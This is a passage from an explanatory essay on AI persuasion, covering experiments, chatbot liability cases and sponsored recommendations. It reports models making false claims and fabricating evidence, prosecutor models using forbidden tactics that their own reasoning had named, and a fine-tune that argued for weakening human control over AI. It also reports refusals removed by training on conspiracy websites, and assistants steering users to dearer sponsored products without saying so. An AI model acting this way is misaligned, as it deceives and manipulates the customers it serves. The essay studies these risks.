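To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, the researchers selected the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, based on the AI model, instruction and training behind each. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. They contained an average of 22.5 checkable claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate, or about 6.8 false claims per conversation. The average condition had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about 0.9 false claims. The selected conversations therefore had about four times as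 many claims as the average condition and more than seven times as many false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint gives slightly lower figures for the most persuasive conversations, with 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 false claims.

The evidence suggests that the false claims were not more persuasive for being false. When the researchers told the larger Llama to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also compared conditions while statistically holding the total number of claims constant, and found no sign that those with more false claims persuaded better. A false claim seems to help about as much as a true one, because either adds to the number of claims. The falsehoods were probably a by-product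 of asking for so many facts, perhaps because a model that has to supply a twentieth fact is more likely to make one up.

Training a model on persuasive text could lead it to deceive people even if nobody intended it to. But fine-tuning made Llama noticeably more accurate without making it any less persuasive. This weakens a defence that a developer might offer, that an effective persuader has to say some false things.

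### When fine-tuning did work

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), working in Toulouse, got a different result from fine-tuning. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, they asked 835 people in the United States to read texts on ten topics, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. They started with a copy of the smaller Llama that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites, which overcame its remaining refusals. They then fine-tuned it on arguments that the developer Anthropic had published for research. Finally, they tried *preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments to favour the stronger.

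Fine-tuning on the arguments raised the average change in attitude from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation produced no significant further increase. GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, even though the researchers had instructed it to persuade and had personalised the texts.

The models' different starting points may explain much of the disagreement with the British experiments. The Toulouse model had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites, so almost any training on decent arguments might have improved it. Hackenburg and colleagues' Llama already had training in ordinary conversation and moved people by 7.3 points. Its training examples were also conversations that models had written under the same kinds of instruction, so they may have taught it little new. The formats also differed. Imitation may help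 less in a conversation, where the model must answer whatever objection comes up, than in a written argument, which can follow a pattern.

The Toulouse study is also the weaker of the two. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their plan in advance, and their data violated several assumptions of their chosen analysis. Their result for GPT-4 is odd, given that a single 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions in Britain by 6.1 points. The study is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning can turn a poor persuader into a competent one, but it provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning improves a good one.

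The study gives a concrete case of a developer losing control of a model it had published. Meta had trained Llama to refuse some requests, a third party weakened those refusals, and the researchers used a small amount of further training to remove what was left. Someone who deliberately removes a safeguard takes on most of the responsibility for what follows. But Meta could have foreseen that someone would do this, because such altered copies are openly available.

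### Persuasion that nobody requested

Training a model to persuade could also affect what it does when nobody has asked it to persuade. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, tested this with the same set of Anthropic arguments. They removed the deceptive ones, which left about 1,000 truthful arguments on harmless subjects, and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on them. They then simulated users who each doubted one of 600 claims, and gave the model no instruction to persuade. Another AI model judged whether the fine-tuned model's first reply tried to talk the user into the claim.

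After fine-tuning, the model argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23%. The rate for claims in favour of weakening human control over AI rose from 25% to 33%, and for plainly harmful claims from zero to 4%. In one case, a simulated user objected to kidnapping and torture, and the model replied that such measures might sometimes be necessary to prevent greater harm. Chang and colleagues also tried *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity towards a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic" without retraining it, but this did not reliably make the model more likely to persuade.

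Every training example consisted of a claim followed by an argument for it, so the model may have learned to defend whatever claim comes up. The study tested one small model and measured attempts to persuade, not whether they succeeded, though an attempt can still be a process harm. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its best sales copy would hardly expect it to start defending conspiracy theories. One study of one model is weak grounds for blaming the shop, but it is reason enough to run an inexpensive test before customers use the model.

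### Competing for simulated customers

Companies usually want sales, votes or attention, and try to change people's minds only as a means to get them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to win these directly. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 fictional characters, who compared two messages at a time and gave reasons for their choices. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's reasons.

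With this second version, Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of contests against those of the untrained model, while the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of theirs, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. El and Zou report this as an increase of 189%, which is correct but makes a fairly rare problem sound common. Both shares rose even though they had told the models to stick to the truth. For example, the description of a watch case did not mention its material, but the trained model advertised it as soft, flexible silicone.

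The pattern has exceptions. Llama's social media posts became slightly more popular after training, while disinformation in them fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In one version of the training, Qwen's sales pitches won almost no extra customers but still misrepresented products more often. As in the British experiments, the falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, they had small Qwen models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and rewarded them for raising an AI juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify anything the prosecutor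 made up. When the juror started out sceptical, training increased the prosecutors' fabrications from about one per trial to more than six.

Some of these invented statements were not lies in the usual sense. Wei and colleagues took them out of the trials and asked the prosecuting model whether each was true of the case. It often answered yes, and it made this mistake more often as training went on. As with Dana's deadline, perhaps no one, not even the model, knew that such a statement was false.

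Both studies relied on simulated audiences, which limits their findings. According to *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), ordinary language models playing a listener do not change their beliefs as people do. They scored 64 on a test of how human their responses were, compared with 80 for real people. In Wei and colleagues' trials, invented evidence was among the tactics most closely linked to a change in the juror's belief, but this may reflect how AI jurors reason more than how people do. El and Zou checked one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices. This supports the gain in appeal, though the participants were not spending their own money.

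### Ordinary models against expert persuaders

Special training may matter less as ordinary models improve. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instructed commercial models from several companies to use facts and evidence, the approach that had worked best in the earlier experiments. The models competed with people at changing opinions about British policy. Their opponents included the winners of a persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

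The advantage appears to come from speed and volume. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. One group of models, limited to human length and speed, made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI.

This may help to explain why *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and estimated the difference at 0.02 standard deviations. Its search ended in May 2025, so the models were older, and seven of its 12 comparisons used a single written message, which gives a model little chance to benefit from its speed. The results varied widely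 between studies, but seven studies are too few to show why.

El-Sayed and colleagues count the use of facts and evidence as rational persuasion only if the recipient can examine them, and hardly anyone could check 37 claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that a large number of arguments might itself signal that a case is strong, which would make it the kind of cue that Petty and Cacioppo associated with the peripheral route. A test for guilt-tripping or false urgency would probably not detect such a cue.

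The participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. A company that deploys such a model therefore cannot reasonably expect customers to catch its mistakes.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Persuasion is also likely to be weaker outside a paid study, where people can ignore a chatbot or close the window. So a developer can expect a typical conversation to have a small lasting effect on one person's opinion, though small effects can add up over millions of conversations. But if a model persuades someone to buy something or make a donation, the money is gone even if the person later changes their mind. In another of the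 experiments, a model persuaded people to give considerably more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

### What a developer can foresee and control

A developer that trains a model to persuade also decides what else to reward or penalise. Wei and colleagues compared several ways to stop their prosecutor models from inventing evidence and using other forbidden tactics, such as pressuring the juror to change its belief. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped a little at first, but the benefit wore off during training. The models sometimes identified a forbidden tactic in their written reasoning and then used it in their arguments. Teaching them to recognise invented evidence made them nearly perfect at spotting it but barely changed how often they used forbidden tactics.

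Subtracting points for each forbidden tactic worked much better, cutting the number of such tactics by more than half. It also made the models less persuasive. The change in the juror's belief grew by about a quarter during training, compared with at least three-quarters when the models were scored only on persuasion. The best results came from combining the penalty with clear instructions and examples of honest argument written by a stronger model. Larger models and human audiences might respond differently. Still, a developer that has such a remedy and rejects it because it reduces sales can fairly be blamed for that choice.

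No developer can predict which false claim its model will make to which customer, but general notice of the risk is enough under the standard of knowledge applied to Nahimana. Developers have had that notice since 2025 from published experiments, which indicate that a model rewarded only for changing minds is likely to make more false claims. A developer that trains a model this way without checking its accuracy has ignored a known risk.

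Developers have less control when the deployer does the optimising, whether through its own reward model or the system prompt. But the deployer may not realise that its instructions can make the model less accurate. In the British experiments, telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to use plenty of facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%, even though the instruction sounds like a request for honesty. A small marketing firm is unlikely to discover this alone. The developer can measure the effect before release and is usually the only party that can do so for every deployer at once, so it should have a duty to run the test and publish the result. A deployer that has seen the result and still asks for persuasive facts should check them before they reach customers.

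## Air Canada's chatbot and a company's duty to stand by its words

In some countries, a company that deploys a chatbot already has a legal duty to check what the chatbot tells customers, at least when a customer spends money because of a false answer. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada.

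Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot wrongly replied that a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept such requests after travel.

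Moffatt also called the airline that day and learned that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the employee said anything about claiming the fare afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, a few days later, a ticket home for $845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. The following February an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem in order to update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

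### What Moffatt had to prove

Moffatt had no lawyer and never named a legal claim. The tribunal member who decided the case, Christopher Rivers, treated it as one of *negligent misrepresentation*, which allows people to recover money they lost by relying on a careless false statement. The claim has five elements, which Rivers took from a 1993 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada:

| What the customer must show | What the tribunal found |
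|---|---|
| The company owed the customer a duty of care | It did, because Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy |
| The company made the statement negligently | Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate |
| The customer reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not |
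| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

The finding of negligence is the least well supported. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested it, so Rivers had little evidence beyond the error itself. An airline that could show careful testing might have done better.

Persuasion experiments cannot settle the last element for an individual, but Rivers only had to decide whether Moffatt had more likely than not acted on the chatbot's answer. He accepted Moffatt's word partly because Moffatt's actions supported it. Moffatt had asked about the discount, applied for it within a week and kept asking for months. This would be harder in Dana's case, because a customer who reads a text message and buys a water filter leaves no such record.

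Rivers awarded $650.88 as the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate, though his own figures give a difference of $670.88. With interest and fees, the total came to $812.02. In practice, the airline had to honour the discount promised in its chatbot's messages.

Air Canada's main defence was that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot, but it did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that a chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website". Treating the chatbot like a member of staff would hardly have helped the airline, since employers are generally liable for what their staff tell customers.

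This reasoning avoids the responsibility gap that worried Matthias. Because the chatbot's statement counted as Air Canada's own, nobody had to ask what the chatbot intended or whether anyone at the airline knew what it had said. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a 2025 California law rules out a similar defence by stopping companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in civil cases that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

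### The correct page one click away

Air Canada's better argument was that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one against the other.

That seems right. Moffatt could not choose between the chatbot and the page by judging which source was more credible, because the same company stood behind both. The link also gave no sign that the page contradicted the chatbot. Someone who has just received a complete answer will probably assume that a link is for further reading. The case would have been closer if the chatbot had told Moffatt to read the conditions on that page before booking.

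The decision carries little formal weight. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that it is not a court decision. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other law academics, called the decision low-level and thought the problem "only rather superficially analyzed". Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step beyond earlier law, which had dealt with pre-programmed tools. It may not go even that far, because the conversation took place in November 2022, before most companies had language models answering customers, and the decision does not rule out that the chatbot was choosing from prewritten replies.

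### A clinic, a search engine and a promise of 100,000 yuan

A German appeal court has since examined the same question much more closely. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a company that offers minimally invasive beauty treatments and whose two managing directors are doctors known to the public as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. In reply to two more questions, it gave the doctors specialist titles that do not exist. It ended all three answers by offering an appointment. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training.

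Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that the contractor who built it had trained it only on the company's own texts, which contained no such error. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this argument in May 2026. It held that the chatbot was a technical means the company used to communicate with patients, much like software that assembles contracts without human help. After the complaint, Aesthetify had stopped the false answers with an extra instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court took this fix as proof that the company had had enough control over the chatbot all along.

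The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if the law had required a breach of a duty of care. Patients considering a cosmetic procedure were obviously going to ask about the doctors' qualifications, so the company or its contractor should have foreseen that the chatbot might invent qualifications and fixed the problem before launch. The judges left open what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

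German law also required less proof than Canadian law did. Its unfair competition rules make a false statement about a business unlawful if it is likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. No patient had to show reliance or loss, and the statement may have persuaded no one. The penalty was mild, as the court ordered the company to stop or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each future breach, and to pay the association €260 for its warning letter. In June 2026, CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed.

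Two weeks after the Hamm ruling, the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), applied a similar idea to Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results. People who searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for "scam" had read that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The summary had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. The judges held that the summary was Google's own statement because it evaluated the search results in new words and asserted connections that none of the linked pages contained. The injured party was the publisher rather than the reader. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that Google would appeal.

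In December 2025, by contrast, a Chinese court held that a company was not liable for what its chatbot had told a user. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) describes the case. A man had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, said he would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he go to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the chatbot could not make a legally binding promise, that the company running it had never meant to offer compensation, and that the man could not reasonably rely on such a promise. It also found that the company was not at fault for the false information, since it had taken the usual technical precautions and warned users about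 errors, and that the man had suffered no actual harm.

The Chinese decision can be reconciled with the Canadian and Hamm ones. An airline knows its refund policy and a clinic knows its doctors' qualifications, so each can check what a chatbot says about its own business. No company can check everything a general-purpose chatbot might be asked. The promise of compensation did concern the company's own affairs, but few people would expect 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a campus, whereas a refund within 90 days sounds like an ordinary airline policy. The Munich ruling is harder to reconcile with them, because Google was answering questions about other people's businesses. The judges thought Google could at least have compared its summary with the pages it summarised, and noted that it had not done so even after the publisher complained.

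Under the Hamm court's reasoning, the seller of the filters would probably be responsible for the false deadline in Dana's text message, even though it never read the message. The message promoted the seller's product, and German unfair competition law also makes a company answer for the contractors it uses. Dana would then have someone to complain to. This reasoning does not settle what the marketing software firm or the developer should pay towards the cost, and neither the Canadian tribunal nor the Hamm court had to decide that.

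### When everything the chatbot says is true

Negligent misrepresentation covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so a half-truth can qualify. If Air Canada's chatbot had said only that a refund form existed for bereaved passengers, the answer might have been true, but Moffatt could still have argued that it left a false impression. That argument would be much weaker if the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the conversation.

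Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, decided a similar case against a customer of the bank bunq. She wanted to stop a dubious company from taking money from her current account. The bank's chatbot suggested several options, including moving the balance to her savings account, which she did. That account allowed only two withdrawals a month, and for more than two months she could not access all of her money. She said that she could barely buy groceries, and claimed €8,159.66 in compensation. Kifid rejected the claim because, straight after suggesting the transfer, the chatbot had mentioned that she had two withdrawals left that month. Kifid held that she bore the risk of not understanding the restriction, and stressed that she had chosen the option herself.

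The decision is defensible on those facts, and the bank had later told her several ways to get her money out. But a rule that covers only missing facts doesn't address emphasis or framing, so a chatbot could mention every drawback once and still argue hard for the more profitable option.

Emotional pressure is harder to bring under the tort. Suppose the airline's chatbot had told Moffatt that a grieving family needs its relatives close, and that few seats remained on the next flight. If both statements were true, Moffatt would have no false statement to point to. There might be no financial loss either, because damages usually depend on the difference between the price paid and the value of the purchase, and a full-price seat is normally worth its price. Any wrong would be a process harm, which a claim for lost money does not address.

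Consumer regulators can go further. In March 2026 the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, told businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. The law firm Ashurst explains that this is the same responsibility they have for an employee, even when another company built the agent. It adds that the regulator considers it likely to be unlawful for an agent to steer or pressure consumers, as well as to mislead them. Dutch regulators have said that companies must make sure their chatbots do not give evasive, misleading or incorrect information, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots can't replace human customer service staff* (2025). These are regulators' readings of the law, and a court would still have to decide where enthusiastic selling turns into pressure.

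Steering would also be hard to prove. A perfume company objected when Google's AI answers listed cheaper imitations of its scents, but the regional court in Berlin, LG Berlin II (2026), refused to prohibit the answers. The claim concerned trademarks, and the judges did not regard the answers as Google's own commercial communication. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) notes that there was also no evidence that Google had favoured particular sellers. The case would be different if sellers had paid for such treatment, but shoppers rarely see evidence of those payments.

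### What a disclaimer can do

Disclaimers work mainly by making it less reasonable to rely on a chatbot's answers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation and lost in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* recounts that the court held that a reasonable user in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact without checking it. OpenAI had repeatedly warned the journalist about errors, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. He found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

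The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. It said that knowing a model sometimes errs was not enough, because then no developer could run one without being liable for every mistake. Walters had also conceded that he suffered no actual damage, so the claim failed on three independent grounds, as Tedone (2026) explains in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*. The case is therefore a poor test of what a warning can achieve alone. A reader who had never used ChatGPT and who believed the accusation would have made the case much harder. In Hangzhou, too, the warnings counted in the company's favour together with its technical precautions.

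A warning that a chatbot may be wrong protects a company less when the chatbot answers questions about the company's own services. Aesthetify argued that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The Hamm judges found no evidence that everyone knows this, thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and observed that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it. Google made a similar argument in Munich, where the judges replied that a company is not excused just because people can check its statements. They also pointed out that the summary itself gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so the case did not test whether a prominent warning beside the text would have helped Google.

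Air Canada also tried to rely on contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy of them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Low (2024) wondered whether the terms included an "entire agreement" clause, which limits a contract to its written text, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada. The tribunal did not need to decide either question.

General warnings also have a practical problem. Telling customers that a chatbot may make mistakes does not help them find the mistakes, and participants in the British persuasion experiments were poor at noticing false claims. Telling Moffatt to confirm the refund rules before paying would have helped far more, though a company that knows its chatbot gets those rules wrong could simply correct the chatbot. And a warning about accuracy does not protect customers from a chatbot that is accurate but pushy.

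## Shopping assistants that favour sponsored products

A shopping assistant can steer customers without saying anything false, by praising the products its operator earns money from and describing the rest flatly. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how well this works. In two experiments at Princeton, 2,012 US residents who regularly read e-books each chose a book from a real catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the titles each person saw as sponsored, without telling them. Sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the others, so any preference for them had to come from how the shop promoted them.

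### Five versions of the same shop

One version of the shop had an ordinary search engine, with two sponsored books at the top of each page of ten results. The other four had a chatbot that looked up five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro or one of two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B.

With *chat placement*, the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. With *active persuasion*, its instructions also told it to talk people into choosing the sponsored book. A *labelled* version did the same, but warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and tagged those products "Sponsored". In the *concealed* version, the instructions told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

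| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming the promoted books | Change in share keeping their book once told (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| Labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

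Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The share of people who chose a sponsored book did not change significantly when a chatbot replaced the search engine, but it more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The five models did not differ significantly, so a deployer could have got this result from any of them with a few lines of instructions. Responsibility therefore falls first on whoever writes those instructions.

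Only 22.3% of people in the active persuasion version and 14.6% in the concealed version reported any bias. But those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting. In the active version, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Most people missed the bias because they never suspected the chatbot, not because the sponsored books were hard to spot.

### Talking down the other books

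Salvi and colleagues identified eleven tactics in the transcripts, six for praising a book and five for criticising one. The models used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and almost never for the others. They were also more likely to link a sponsored book to the customer's stated tastes (a gap of 65 percentage points), to make impressive claims about its reception that nobody could verify from the catalogue (43 points), and to cite its popularity (33 points). Plainly false claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points.

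The models added caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them a flat description with no reason to read the book 42 points more often. These two tactics were most closely linked to a customer choosing a sponsored book, followed by the appeal to personal taste. The models seem to have sold the sponsored books largely by making the alternatives sound dull. However, the researchers did not assign the tactics at random, so some customers may have both prompted these tactics and been easier to persuade.

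This kind of steering is difficult to catch by reading one conversation. A caveat that a novel starts slowly may be true, but the contrast between a warm description of one book and a cool description of another misleads the customer. She will take the difference as evidence about the books, when a random draw decided which book got which description. Jones and Bergen's point about true statements that add up to a false impression applies here, but seeing the pattern requires comparing many conversations and knowing which products were sponsored, which the deployer can do and the customer can't.

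Like the customer, an author whose book the chatbot talked down has a complaint, because the author loses a sale without ever learning why.

### Were the buyers harmed?

After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between versions. If the chatbot had pressed people into choosing books they did not want, more of them should have taken the dollar. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced people.

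The test is evidence against one kind of outcome harm, since the persuaded customers did not end up with books they valued less than other customers valued theirs. But it compares the chosen book with a dollar, not with the book the customer would otherwise have picked. A reader can miss a novel she would have loved and still prefer her second choice to a dollar. The choice was also not very important to most participants, since about two-thirds took the dollar even though the average book cost $7.40. A bad pick was also unlikely because the catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades. An assistant selling insurance or mattresses could do more harm.

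The researchers then revealed which books they had promoted and let everyone choose again. In the three persuasion versions, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only about a third had kept their book in the first place, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. They had learned how the chatbot had treated them but nothing new about the book itself, so their reaction looks like an objection to process harm.

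Some of the 5-point drop was probably a reaction to the debriefing, though, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. With chat placement, where the model had not tried to persuade anyone, the share still fell by 3.2 points, so persuasion may account for only about 2 of the 5 points.

### Advertisements beside the answer

Companies began selling advertising in AI products at about the time of these experiments. Google put advertisements in its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by December, according to Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) in *Just Ask for a Table*. That month, OpenAI postponed its advertising plans to focus on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. It began showing advertisements on 9 February 2026 to American adults on its free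 and cheapest paid plans. By late August, they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October, OpenAI had more than 100,000 advertisers and offered advertising in 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI's main rule for advertising in ChatGPT is that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" (*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, 2026). The company labels advertisements and keeps them separate from the answer, at first below it. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it matches them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements the user has responded to before. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI shows no advertisements to users it believes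 are under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. Free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

OpenAI also runs its advertising system separately from the one that writes ChatGPT's replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The advertising system also uses a language model, which reads the conversation and proposes advertisements. What a user tells ChatGPT can therefore affect which advertisement appears, but OpenAI says the advertisement does not affect the reply.

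If OpenAI keeps to these rules, its advertisements are closer to the placement versions of the bookshop, which moved few customers, and the 61.2% figure does not apply to them. That figure indicates what a company might gain by letting sponsors influence the answer itself, which is a large temptation. Users would struggle to tell if a company did this. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, ask whether a model's answer to a political question might depend on which party had paid the company. A company that has publicly promised independent answers could not later claim that it didn't understand why they matter.

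Labels may help keep advertisements out of answers. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, showed people the same answer with the same advertisement in different places. When the advertisement had a "Sponsored" label, people's preference shifted towards having it at the end. A company that labels its advertisements therefore has more incentive to put them below the answer than one that hides them.

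As a middle course, *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the model finish its answer and then inserting labelled advertisements between the paragraphs, using text the advertiser has already submitted. The company can check that text before anyone sees it. Nobody could have checked the false deadline in Dana's text message in this way if the model made it up while writing.

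A newer product is harder to classify. In January OpenAI said that users might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions before buying. In September it began testing "business-sponsored agents" with some American advertisers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI将ChatGPT广告扩展至26个新市场 覆盖国家总数增至89个* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. If such an agent talks to customers on the advertiser's behalf, a label can show them whom it represents, but everything it then says may be sales talk. That would resemble the labelled version of the bookshop much more than a banner under an answer.

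### The dearer flight

In the bookshop, the model had instructions to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a gentler prompt. They had 23 models play a travel-booking assistant whose system prompt encouraged but did not order it to favour a few sponsoring airlines. Each model had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Rewording the hint made no significant difference. All the models received the same hint, so these differences come from how the developers built and trained them. A developer therefore shares responsibility for how readily its model puts a deployer's interests before a customer's.

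Models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. This could be described as consideration for people on low incomes, or as charging the rich more because they can pay. The difference doesn't seem to come from calculating the company's profit. When Maier and colleagues repeated part of the study with GPT-3.5, raising the company's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80.

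In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the customer had already chosen an unsponsored airline and asked to book it. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers, so a customer would have little basis for the kind of claim Moffatt won against Air Canada. But when the models brought up the sponsored flight, they didn't mention that it was sponsored 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models that most often recommended the cheaper flight, left this out about 98% of the time.

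The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, treats an advertisement as deceptive if people cannot recognise it as one and it misleads them into thinking it is impartial. A travel company could break that rule without deciding to hide anything, by asking a model to prioritise its partners' flights and leaving the rest to the model.

A deployer also can't reliably fix the problem by telling the model to put the customer first. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. The deployer therefore has to test what its model recommends, and counting sales is not enough. *TourMart* (2026) points out that travel companies compare versions of a chatbot by counting bookings. By that measure, a version that steers travellers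 to a worse but more profitable hotel will look just as successful as one that finds them a better hotel. A company that counts only sales can remain unaware of the harm it causes, but that ignorance results from its own choice of measure.

### Asking for a table

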